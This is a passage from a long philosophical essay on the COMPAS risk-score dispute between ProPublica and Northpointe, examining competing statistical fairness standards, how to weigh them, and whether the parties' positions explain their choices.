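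They applied this to 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's dataset, using arrests for violent crime within two years as the outcome. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race and was slightly more accurate than COMPAS's violence score (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance). They then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, each time setting the thresholds on 70% of the defendants and testing them on the rest.

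With a single threshold, the court would have detained 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, and 14% of the white defendants who did not. If the court had made these rates equal, released defendants would have committed an estimated 7% more violent crime, and 14% of the people in detention would have been low-risk, meaning that the single threshold would have released them. For every 1,000 defendants, the court would have jailed 42 low-risk people and released 42 riskier people in their place.

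These figures are for equal false positive rates only. Full error-rate parity also requires equal false negative rates. Adding that requirement cannot make the safest available rule any safer, so on the same assumptions full parity would reduce safety by at least as much.

The estimated 7% rise in crime is relative to an ideal court that always follows the safest threshold, not to the actual level of crime in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also assumed that all violent crimes do equal harm and that all detentions do equal harm. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since jailing a mother who is her children's only carer probably does more harm than jailing someone without children. They counted only immediate effects, which leaves out, for example, any effect of detention on the defendant's later chances of finding work.

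"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" measures violent crime by arrests, which may reflect policing as well as offending. The paper treats this problem as less serious for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial distribution of people arrested for violence is similar to what victims report. Its estimate also holds the number of detentions fixed. The paper notes that a county could instead reduce the harm from mistakes without race-specific thresholds, by raising the detention threshold for everyone or ordering supervision in the community in place of jail.

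Better predictions would help too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives does not necessarily increase false negatives. This is true if a more accurate tool is available, and a model built by Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggests that COMPAS could have been somewhat more accurate. But a court already using the best available predictions would still have to choose between the safest rule and one with equal false positive rates.

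Equal false positive rates may also harm the people they are meant to help. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so much of the benefit of detaining a dangerous person goes to his own community. If the harms and benefits of detention stay within each community and are about the same for everyone, a single threshold is best for each community and for the whole county. On these assumptions, releasing riskier Black defendants to equalise the rates would make Black residents less safe overall.

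Someone who favours equal rates can accept this and reply that a harmless man in jail still has a complaint, even if his neighbours are safer, because the policy harms him and mostly benefits them. If the 7% estimate is right, both sides know how much safety would be lost under equal rates, but they can still disagree about whether equal rates are worth that loss.

### Is the disagreement one of belief or attitude?

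A clash of values can be understood as a conflict of beliefs or of attitudes. Cognitivists, who include moral realists, understand it as a conflict of beliefs. On their view, ProPublica and Northpointe held incompatible beliefs about whether unequal false positive rates gave Black defendants a legitimate complaint.

In 1944 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described another possibility, which he called *disagreement in attitude*. Two friends choosing where to have dinner together may know everything about two restaurants and still disagree because they want different things. Stevenson thought that moral disagreements are fundamentally like this, though they often involve disagreements in belief as well. If one friend wants to avoid the first restaurant because he thinks it is expensive, showing him the menu may change his mind, but if he simply dislikes the food, perhaps no other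 fact about the restaurant will.

On this account, ProPublica disapproved of courts relying on a tool whose mistakes fell so unequally, and Northpointe approved or at least did not mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement explains that, if moral convictions are desires, two people can disagree morally by having desires that cannot both be satisfied. The impossibility result matters to this account because it explains why a desire for equally reliable flags conflicts with a desire for equal error rates.

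Two parties can have conflicting desires without disagreeing morally, as Northpointe and a rival company might if both wanted the same county's contract. A defender of Stevenson's view therefore has to say what makes an attitude a moral one. Perhaps it is that the person is prepared to apply the attitude to everyone, including himself. ProPublica's attitude would pass this test if its reporters would have objected just as strongly to a higher false positive rate for white defendants. Northpointe's would pass if its statisticians would have defended a competitor's product on the same grounds.

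It is hard to tell from the exchange which account is right. According to the encyclopedia, both camps can agree that moral disagreements typically involve conflicting desires, so finding that the parties' desires conflicted would not settle whether their beliefs did too. The accounts differ more clearly about what counts as a mistake. If Stevenson is right, someone could know every fact, reason perfectly and not care at all how errors are distributed, without having missed anything. A cognitivist who is also a moral realist can say that this person has missed a moral truth.

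### The same values in different proportions

ProPublica and Northpointe may have been closer than either account suggests. ProPublica's July reply implies it saw some value in reliable flags. Northpointe conceded less about error rates, but a defender of its standard could agree that unequal error rates are regrettable and still think reliability matters more. *Value pluralists* hold that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to the others. On their view, two people can accept the same values and disagree only about how much weight each should have.

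Zehlike and colleagues designed a procedure that makes such a disagreement explicit. It mixes calibration with the two balance conditions, and the user gives each of the three a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Roughly, each defendant keeps their rank within their group, and their new score is a weighted average of the scores given to someone at that rank by three versions, one for each condition.

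Suppose that the three versions would give a particular defendant 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50, and that the court flags anyone with a score of 0.5 or more. Two advisers value all three conditions but weight them differently:

| | Calibration | Balance for non-reoffenders | Balance for reoffenders | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under each condition | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| First adviser's weights | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.515 |
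| Second adviser's weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The two advisers weigh the considerations differently, so the first flags the defendant and the second does not. They agree about his record, his risk and which considerations matter, so neither can change the other's mind by pointing to something the other has overlooked.

They can still give reasons for their weights. Zehlike and colleagues call the choice "deeply normative" and suggest arguments on each side. One could give the most weight to equalising false positive rates, because a wrongful loss of liberty is so serious. Or one could emphasise false negatives, because a person who wrongly avoids jail gets an undeserved advantage, which should not go to one group more than another. Zehlike and colleagues add that danger to the public is probably not a reason to equalise false negative rates, because it should not matter to a victim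 which group the offender belongs to, and equal rates do not in themselves mean fewer crimes.

The appropriate weights may also depend on the decision. Zehlike and colleagues think false negatives may deserve more weight for a large loan with little collateral, since a default could be disastrous for the borrower. For a small, well-secured loan, being wrongly refused may be the greater harm, and they suggest the first adviser's weights as an example for such loans.

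When Zehlike and colleagues tried the procedure on COMPAS, it changed the classification of only a few defendants near the cutoff. They reported detailed results by sex, not race, for people with a score of 5. Women with that score lost their flag under all four sets of weights tested. Men kept it when calibration had all the weight, but lost it when the three conditions had equal weight. About half of these men reoffended, so the data gave little reason either to flag them or not to. Zehlike and colleagues concluded that it would be better to abandon COMPAS than to turn "random guessing into fair random guessing", and people who weight the conditions very differently could agree with that.

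Value judgements can also enter in two places. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a method that minimises a weighted sum of errors, with one weight for false negatives and another for false positives, while keeping the difference between the groups' false negative rates within a chosen limit. The ratio of the weights reflects how bad one mistake is compared with the other, like c and d in the threshold model. The limit reflects how much inequality between groups one will accept. Two people can agree on the weights and still disagree on the limit.

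People who weigh fairness and the decision-maker's goal differently still have reason to reject some tools. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the *Pareto frontier*, the set of decision rules that cannot be improved on either fairness or the decision-maker's goal without doing worse on the other. If a county's rule is not on the frontier, some other rule is better in one respect and no worse in the other, so everyone who values both should prefer it. A dispute about weights is therefore about which rule on the frontier to choose. But drawing the frontier requires first choosing a measure of fairness, and ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about that too.

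### Is there a right way to weigh them?

A disagreement about weights can still have a right answer. Two doctors can agree on all the symptoms that matter, weigh them differently and reach different diagnoses, although the patient has only one disease. Similarly, a moral realist can say that at least one of the two advisers gives some consideration too much or too little weight, even if neither can prove it.

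The realist then has to explain how anyone could know the right weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit thought it too early to despair of agreement in ethics, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. Work on the fairness of predictive algorithms is much younger still. But there is less reason to hope for future agreement on weights than on principles. A counterexample can refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, whereas it is hard to imagine an example showing that equality deserves a weight of 0.35 rather than 0.40.

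An anti-realist can explain this easily. If weights express how much people care about different things, there is no independent fact for the advisers to discover. They can still think some weights are better than others. The second adviser can oppose the first adviser's weights and try to persuade the county to reject them. She can also criticise him for inconsistency if he gives equality more weight when it benefits people like him.

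Some relativists try to preserve more of the idea that the advisers contradict each other. In one version, which the encyclopedia connects with *assessor relativism*, both advisers are judging the same claim, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Any observer will therefore find that at most one adviser is right, though observers with different standards may disagree about which one. This fits how the dispute looks to people who take a side, but it doesn't help a county decide whose standards to use.

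A third view is that the answer is *indeterminate* within limits. Perhaps fairness requires giving some weight to both reliability and equal error rates, but no single precise combination is correct. The court should still flag a defendant who would score above 0.5 under every reasonable set of weights, and the county should still choose one tool over another if every such set favours it. Only cases like the one in the table, where reasonable weights give different results, would have no right answer.

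On this view, ProPublica could have been right in 2016 that a gap of 21 points was too large, if a county could have narrowed it without losing much reliability. Northpointe could also have been right that fairness did not require closing the gap completely. But both would have been wrong to treat their own standard as the only acceptable one.

The indeterminate view explains why reasonable people might never agree on exact weights, without denying that some weights are wrong. But someone has to say which weights are reasonable. A person who gives equal error rates no weight will deny that zero is outside the reasonable range, so the original disagreement becomes one about the limits of that range.

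### Leaving the choice to politics

A county must decide how to use a risk score before philosophers settle this question. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong argues that choosing a fairness measure is primarily a political decision. No tool can satisfy every reasonable measure, and any choice also requires balancing fairness against other goods, such as public safety. Different measures favour different people, such as judges or defendants. Wong thinks that in a democracy, people significantly affected by the choice should have a say in it, so researchers and companies should not make it for them.

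Wong adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care, where no budget can meet every reasonable claim and people disagree about priorities. It has four conditions:

- *Publicity.* Decision-makers must publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they should explain in plain language whom the choice will help and harm.
- *Relevance.* The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people looking for mutually acceptable terms would recognise as relevant.
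- *Revision and appeals.* People must be able to challenge the decision, and decision-makers must be able to change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- *Regulation.* Public authorities must make sure that the other three conditions are met, including by private companies.

A simple vote does not meet these conditions. Wong criticises a proposal to let people vote on which information an algorithm may use, because it adds up their preferences without requiring them to exchange reasons. Under the procedure, Northpointe would also have had to do more than it did in 2016. Wong gives the company credit for publishing its measure of fairness and its reasons after ProPublica's criticism, but defendants in Broward County had no part in choosing that measure.

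Wong also considers a stricter version of the relevance condition, from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers should look for the option most acceptable to those who find it least acceptable. For Broward County, that would mean comparing the strongest objections to each policy. A harmless Black defendant might object to a single threshold because it exposes people like him to more mistakes. A low-risk white defendant might object to equal false positive rates because he would be jailed under that policy but free under a single threshold. A future victim might also object to equal rates because a single threshold would have kept her attacker in jail. The condition ensures that the county hears all three objections, but Wong accepts that it does not provide a standard for deciding between them.

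Wong assumes that the disagreement is intractable and that the competing preferences are morally justifiable. Someone who thinks one of the standards has already been refuted will reject the second assumption. They might still accept the procedure, since a county has to act even when its residents cannot agree about who is mistaken, but they would not have to think the result is fair. A defendant could take part in the discussion, lose, and recognise the county's right to use the score while still believing that using it is unjust to him.

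## Do the parties' positions explain which standard they chose?

Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts, and ProPublica took up the cause of defendants whom the tool had wrongly classified. Perhaps each side defined fairness by the question that mattered most to the people it had in mind. This explanation fits Northpointe fairly well and ProPublica less well. It does not explain why people with nothing to gain or lose from COMPAS disagree about the same standards. Even where it is right, it explains only how someone came to hold a view, and the view may still be correct.

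### Whose question is it?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave an influential lecture on this theme, *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2018). He described the mathematical definitions as "laden with values and politics" and said that technical considerations could not settle moral debates. According to published notes on the lecture, he also said that different stakeholders focus on different metrics. Julia Stoyanovich, who teaches data science at New York University, based one of her slides on his. On her slide, a decision-maker asks how many of the people labelled low-risk will reoffend, and a defendant asks how likely he is to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

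Each role can raise more than one question, though, and the Broward counts give a different answer to each.

| Who is asking | Question | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge thinking of detaining someone | How many flagged people reoffend? | 63% | 59% |
| A judge thinking of releasing someone | How many people rated low risk reoffend? | 35% | 29% |
| A defendant not yet scored, who is sure he will not reoffend | How likely am I to be flagged? | 45% | 23% |
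| A defendant not yet scored, who is not sure | How likely am I to be flagged and then not reoffend? | 22% | 14% |
| A defendant who has been flagged | How often are flags like mine wrong? | 37% | 41% |

A defendant who has already been flagged has the same reason as the judge to ask how reliable flags are. Northpointe's standard measures this reliability, which is slightly lower for white defendants. ProPublica's figure is useful to a defendant who has not yet been scored and assumes he will not reoffend, because it estimates his chance of being flagged. A person's role therefore narrows the choice of standard but does not determine it.

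### Four kinds of position

"Position" can mean at least four things, and each leads us to expect something different:

- *Role* is the part someone plays in the process. If it explains the choice, judges and probation officers should ask about reliability and defendants about wrongful flags, whatever the figures turn out to be.
- *Material interest* is what someone stands to gain or lose. A company should defend whichever standard its product meets, and change standards if the figures change.
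- *Group membership* should make Black residents of Broward County keener on equal error rates than white residents, because the existing gap hurts harmless Black defendants. If the gap ran the other way, so should the preferences.
- *Professional training* should lead people to apply the tests their field taught them, to every product and regardless of who benefits. The differences that Mulligan and colleagues found between professions make this plausible.

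In 2016, Northpointe's role, interest and training all favoured predictive parity. The company served courts, its product came close to meeting that standard, and its founders included a professor of statistics. We therefore cannot tell from the argument about race which of these influenced the company. To find out, we need a case in which they favour different standards.

In *The COMPAS case*, a 2025 paper about teaching the dispute to computer science students, Rodà divides 6,172 of the Broward defendants by sex and compares the positive predictive values for men and women. The other rates can be calculated from the same counts.

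| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2,396 of 4,997 = 48% | 413 of 1,175 = 35% |
| FPR | 788 of 2,601 = 30% | 230 of 762 = 30% |
| FNR | 909 of 2,396 = 38% | 167 of 413 = 40% |
| PPV | 1,487 of 2,275 = 65% | 246 of 476 = 52% |

Between the sexes, COMPAS comes close to error-rate parity but misses predictive parity by almost 14 points, the reverse of the pattern for race. If ProPublica had accused the tool of bias against women because its flags were less reliable for them, a company guided by its interest would have replied that the error rates were nearly equal, while one guided by its role or training would have had to admit that COMPAS failed the standard the company believed in. Nobody tested Northpointe this way in 2016, but something similar happened a year later.

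### Northpointe's use of error rates

Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, studied ProPublica's article and Northpointe's reply using critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how powerful speakers try to control what others think about an issue. She concludes that Northpointe's preference for predictive values was self-serving. Her best evidence is the company's 2017 guide for practitioners, which reported that COMPAS had similar error rates across groups in a sample from a Californian county and presented this as "evidence of model error fairness". In 2016, when the error rates were unequal, Northpointe had said that such figures were of no practical use to someone assessing an offender.

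Northpointe might have changed its mind for good reasons. By the end of 2017, the impossibility proofs had made equal error rates a familiar standard, and a company can reasonably report how its product does on a test its critics care about. But its old objection, that a practitioner does not know who will reoffend, also applied in California, so if it justified dismissing the unequal rates in Florida, it also made the equal rates in California irrelevant.

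Hamilton found a similar tension within the 2016 reply. Northpointe supported its claim of accuracy equity with the area under the curve, which was 0.69 for each race. This statistic summarizes the true positive and false positive rates at every possible cutoff, and Northpointe told ProPublica not to use those rates. Its stated reason was that they are conditional on outcomes nobody knows at the hearing, but the area under the curve is conditional on the same outcomes. One can consistently care about how well a score ranks people and not about its error rates at a single cutoff, but that was not the reason Northpointe gave.

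The company's vocabulary also helped its case. It called false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors", and the shares of flags and low ratings that turned out wrong "Target Population Errors", capitalizing both phrases as if they were established terms. Hamilton found neither phrase in the company's publicly available documents from before the dispute. She also tested the racial differences in the reliability of flags and of low ratings, which Northpointe had called slight. Both were statistically significant among 5,278 defendants, and the company had not reported a test of either.

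Hamilton deliberately concentrated on Northpointe because it owned the product, and in a separate description of her method, she says she aims to test claims that appear to serve the speaker's interests. Her evidence therefore does not show how much self-interest there was in the other party's document. Still, the reversal over error rates does not depend on her method, since anyone can compare the two documents. The reversal is what we would expect if self-interest had influenced the company, and it is hard to explain by role or training alone.

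### Why did journalists take the defendants' side?

Their role as reporters may have influenced which standard ProPublica's reporters chose, even though they were not facing bail hearings where COMPAS might flag them. In its mission statement, which Hamilton quotes, ProPublica promises to expose abuses of power and betrayals of public trust. Reporters who do this work will naturally look for people an institution has harmed, and in Broward County these included harmless defendants with high scores.

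Narayanan has since tried to explain why so many professions came to discuss algorithms in terms of fairness at all. He suggests that each had its own reason:

- Computer scientists and statisticians could turn fairness into a clean mathematical problem and set aside the organisation that uses the algorithm.
- Legal scholars found new puzzles under an established body of anti-discrimination law.
- Journalists could rely on readers' strong moral reactions to discrimination, which a lack of procedural protections rarely provokes.
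- Vendors found demands for fairness much less threatening than demands for systemic reform, and could meet them with technical adjustments.

He admits that these are broad generalisations about communities, and he thinks shared beliefs held the coalition of campaigners and academics together more than material interests did. His reasons also explain why people asked whether COMPAS treated two races differently before asking whether a state may jail anyone for crimes they have not committed. They don't explain the choice between ProPublica and Northpointe, since Northpointe accepted the first question and answered it differently.

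ProPublica's reporters might also have chosen their standard because they needed a striking finding, and the false positive rates were more striking than the positive predictive values. Northpointe accused them of selecting only the statistics that they thought supported their claim. But ProPublica published the positive predictive values in its methodological paper, released its data, and conceded in July that flags were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Reporters who cared only about the story's effect would have had little reason to give critics this evidence.

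Kevin Whiteacre does not fit the expected pattern either. He worked for the Salvation Army's correctional services, yet he compared wrongful classifications, as ProPublica later did. His 2006 study, which ProPublica cites, examined a risk tool other than COMPAS among 532 men in a work-release programme. He reported that the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men.

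The defendant Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS after a Wisconsin court sentenced him partly on the basis of his score. As Rodà recounts, he argued that the tool denied him due process and treated him differently because he was a man. He did not base his case on how often COMPAS wrongly flags people like him. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of the scores in sentencing but required that judges be told of the tool's limitations, including possible racial bias.

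Flores and colleagues' choice is easier to explain by their position. They defended the testing profession's standard in a journal of the federal courts, and the U.S. Courts introduction to that issue praises the risk tool that federal probation officers use. Role and training again favour the same standard, so this example does not help us separate their effects.

### People with no stake in COMPAS

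If positions explained the whole disagreement, people without a position should mostly agree. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) surveyed members of the public, asking 100 online workers about algorithms that predict crime and 100 about algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people, with their race, sex and actual outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each question based on earlier answers, so it needed at most 20 to identify the fairness standard that best matched a person's choices.

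The main experiment compared four standards. The first requires the same share of flags to be wrong in each group, which amounts to predictive parity. The second requires equal false negative rates, which is half of error-rate parity. The others were equal overall error and *demographic parity*, which requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group. Partly because of the publicity about COMPAS, Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people judging crime predictions to favour equal false positive or false negative rates. But demographic parity best matched people's choices for both crime and cancer predictions.

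Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four measures to see at a glance, because it only requires counting the flags, and this might explain why participants favoured it. Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing participants the other measures already calculated, and the result stayed the same. But participants were judging which algorithm was "discriminatory", and they might have answered differently if asked which one a court should use. COMPAS failed demographic parity by a wide margin in Broward County, but ProPublica had accepted that more Black defendants would get higher scores, so neither side had defended the standard that participants favoured.

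In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 online workers to each compare two models for bail decisions. One model equalised one property between races and let another differ, and the second model did the opposite. Participants leaned towards equalising false positive rates over equalising accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and for every trade-off a substantial minority strongly preferred the other side. Accuracy is not the same as predictive parity, so this was not quite the choice between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. Still, the study shows that people outside the dispute can disagree when they see the same trade-off.

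Context also matters. Srivastava and colleagues report that in a study of loans by Saxena and others, people preferred to give applicants chances in proportion to how likely each was to be the best choice, a principle similar to calibration. The same person might therefore favour one standard for loans and another for bail, even if her interests stayed the same.

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examined which facts about a defendant people think an algorithm may fairly use in bail decisions. Participants' answers varied with their political views and personal experience of the bail system. Group membership and experience therefore plausibly influence what people call fair, but we cannot infer from someone's opinion about using a defendant's family history whether they want equal error rates.

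Rodà's students have no stake in the dispute, and they keep changing their minds. When he shows them ProPublica's photographs of a Black woman with a high score and a white man with a low one, they often conclude at once that the tool is racist. The distribution of scores and the error rates seem to confirm it. After they read Northpointe's reply, many come to think that COMPAS is fair on the whole, and he then shows them the figures for women. This is a teacher's account, without a comparison group, but it suggests that people tend to accept whichever statistic they have just been shown, which would be an alternative to explaining their choice of standard by their position.

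Undark's *To Reform Criminal Justice, Design a Racist Algorithm?* quotes Narayanan asking philosophers for guidelines for resolving the trade-offs between fairness standards. The philosophers who took up the question disagreed. Hedden and Long reject equal error rates as a requirement of fairness, Loi and Heitz describe a case in which equal error rates matter and equally reliable labels do not, and Castro thinks neither standard is necessary for fairness. None of them sells risk scores or appears to have been arguing for a client.

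We can test the hypothesis that people's positions explain which standard they chose only if we know their positions before we learn their choice. Some philosophers, too, are no doubt influenced by a supervisor or have a reputation to protect. But if we look for such influences after learning what someone believes, we will always find one that fits, and the hypothesis no longer predicts anything.

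### What happens when people are given a side?

Experiments that assign positions at random avoid this difficulty. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review a series of such experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The experimenters made one person in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each person privately guessed what a judge had awarded and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. Participants earned a bonus if their guess was close to the judge's award, so they had a reason to be accurate.

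Plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 higher than defendants, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher. Both had read the same evidence and had been randomly assigned to their sides. They also rated arguments for their own side as more important than those for the other, even when asked to judge as a neutral party would.

In a later experiment, some people learned their role before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,500 in the first group and $7,000 in the second, and 28% of pairs failed to settle in the first group, compared with 6% in the second. This suggests that much of the bias arose during reading, because people who knew their side gave more weight to the evidence that suited it.

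These findings make it likely that Northpointe's employees sincerely believed their defence. Someone who reads ProPublica's article as an attack on her company's product will find objections to the article unusually persuasive, even if she does not intend to mislead anyone. By July the reporters were not neutral readers either, because they had published a story and had to defend it.

In a lawsuit over money like the motorcyclist's, many honest estimates are possible and each side can shade its own a little, but ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on almost every number and differed over which one mattered. The participants' ratings of arguments are the closest parallel to the COMPAS dispute, since choosing a standard partly means deciding how much weight to give the arguments for it. A direct test would randomly assign people to advise a court or a defendant, show some of them the Broward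 figures for race and others the figures for sex, and ask which standard the court should adopt. If role affects the choice of standard, the advisers should divide in the same way over both sets of figures. If they simply want to win, those defending the tool should switch standards.

Babcock and Loewenstein also found that asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Telling people about the bias did not help much, because they assumed it affected the other side. ProPublica did something like listing its own weaknesses in July 2016, when it granted that the tool served judges as intended. Northpointe made no comparable concession about defendants in its reply.

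### What would the explanation prove?

Even if Northpointe defended predictive parity only because COMPAS came close to meeting it, predictive parity might still be what fairness requires. A bicycle dealer may say that cycling is healthy to sell bicycles, but the claim is still true. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from the *genetic fallacy*.

The origin of a belief can still give us a reason to stop relying on it. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of such an argument:

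1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the claim was true.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

The conclusion is about whether the person is justified in making the claim, and leaves open whether the claim is true. The argument depends on its second step, and once we distinguish the four kinds of position, they do not all do equally badly at that step.

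Northpointe's material interest in COMPAS is the clearest case of a party's position explaining its choice of standard. If the company would have endorsed whichever standard favoured COMPAS, its endorsement is evidence of how the product performed, but not of what is fair. The 2017 guide is evidence, though not proof, that Northpointe would have done so.

A role is different, because it can help a person see some relevant facts as well as hide others. Someone who spent a month in jail before the charges were dropped knows what it is like to lose work and time with his children because of a mistaken detention. A judge knows how little she can find out about a defendant in a short hearing. Each has learned something relevant, and each may give it too much weight. It would be wrong to discount the former prisoner's view just because his experience caused it, since a fair decision should take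 that experience into account. Similarly, a psychologist trained to test for equal prediction may be repeating a habit or applying a sound lesson, and we can only tell which by examining her field's reasons for adopting the test.

One useful check is whether a party would keep its standard if the standard went against it. Northpointe defended COMPAS on race with a measure by which the tool treats women unfairly, so it would pass if it accepted that result. ProPublica would pass if it had no complaint about the error rates for men and women, which are nearly equal. A critic who thinks the history of racism makes unequal errors unjust need not object as strongly to a tool that wrongly flags harmless white defendants more often, but she should be able to give that history as her reason and apply the same reason to other groups with a similar history.

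If a party fails the check, we can no longer treat its word as evidence, but we can still consider its arguments. Anyone can assess Northpointe's objection to error rates without trusting the company. Long and Hedden reject error-rate parity for their own reasons, so proof that Northpointe was insincere would not weaken their case.

Partiality does affect what each side could claim to know. On McGrath's principle, your belief isn't knowledge if someone as well placed to judge as you are denies it. If self-interest distorted the judgement of Northpointe's employees, they were less well placed than ProPublica's reporters, and their dissent alone would not have undermined the reporters' knowledge, though an impartial philosopher's dissent still might.

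Enoch and Mackie disagree about whether there are moral truths, but both can explain a party's moral view by its position. For Enoch, interests distort people's view of moral truths, so disagreement between interested parties is no evidence against such truths. For Mackie, once someone's position explains her belief, we need not suppose that she perceived a moral fact. We cannot tell from the COMPAS exchange alone which of them is right, because both expect a vendor to defend its product. They differ more over people with no product to defend. Enoch's view would gain support if the disagreement faded as interests were removed. So far it has not faded among the philosophers, though they have been arguing about risk scores for only a few years.

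### Choosing without knowing your position

Another way to deal with partiality is to ask what people would choose if they did not know who they were. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their race, class and talents. He designed it for choosing a society's basic institutions, but we can also apply it to bail decisions. The chooser might turn out to be a harmless Black defendant, a dangerous white one, or someone a released defendant later attacks.

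First suppose she knows only that she will be a defendant who would not reoffend. COMPAS flagged 1,154 of the 3,283 such people in Broward County, or 35%. If a county wrongly flagged the same number of people but at equal rates for Black and white defendants, it would flag 35% of the non-reoffenders in each group. Because the veil hides her race, her own chance of being wrongly flagged is 35% either way, and the inequality ProPublica complained about does not affect it. If she cares only about her own prospects, she has no reason to prefer equal rates, and she would vote against them if they raised the total number of wrongful flags even slightly.

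The economist John Harsanyi thought that an impartial chooser should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick whatever gives the best average result. On the assumptions of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, that is a single threshold for everyone, because the rule that prevents the most violent crime with a fixed number of detentions also detains the fewest people who would not have committed any. Harsanyi's method therefore favours Northpointe's side, or at least the policy usually defended along with calibration. But the method is based only on averages, and anyone who thinks the distribution of mistakes matters in itself will object that it leaves out the point in dispute.

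Rawls rejected this reliance on averages. He thought people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off group. If that group is harmless Black defendants, they should choose equal false positive rates, provided that this lowers the rate for Black defendants. If it is the victims of violent crime, they should choose the single threshold. The answer depends on how we divide people into groups, which the veil does not determine.

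The standard a defendant would choose behind the veil also depends on what it hides from her. Suppose she doesn't know her race but knows how risky the evidence makes her look. Her race could then determine whether she goes to jail if each race has a separate threshold, but not if everyone faces the same one. Now suppose she doesn't know her race but knows that she will not reoffend. Her chance of being wrongly flagged then depends on her race unless the false positive rates are equal. To decide what she may know, we first have to decide whether a court should treat people alike because they pose the same apparent risk or because they will behave in the same way.
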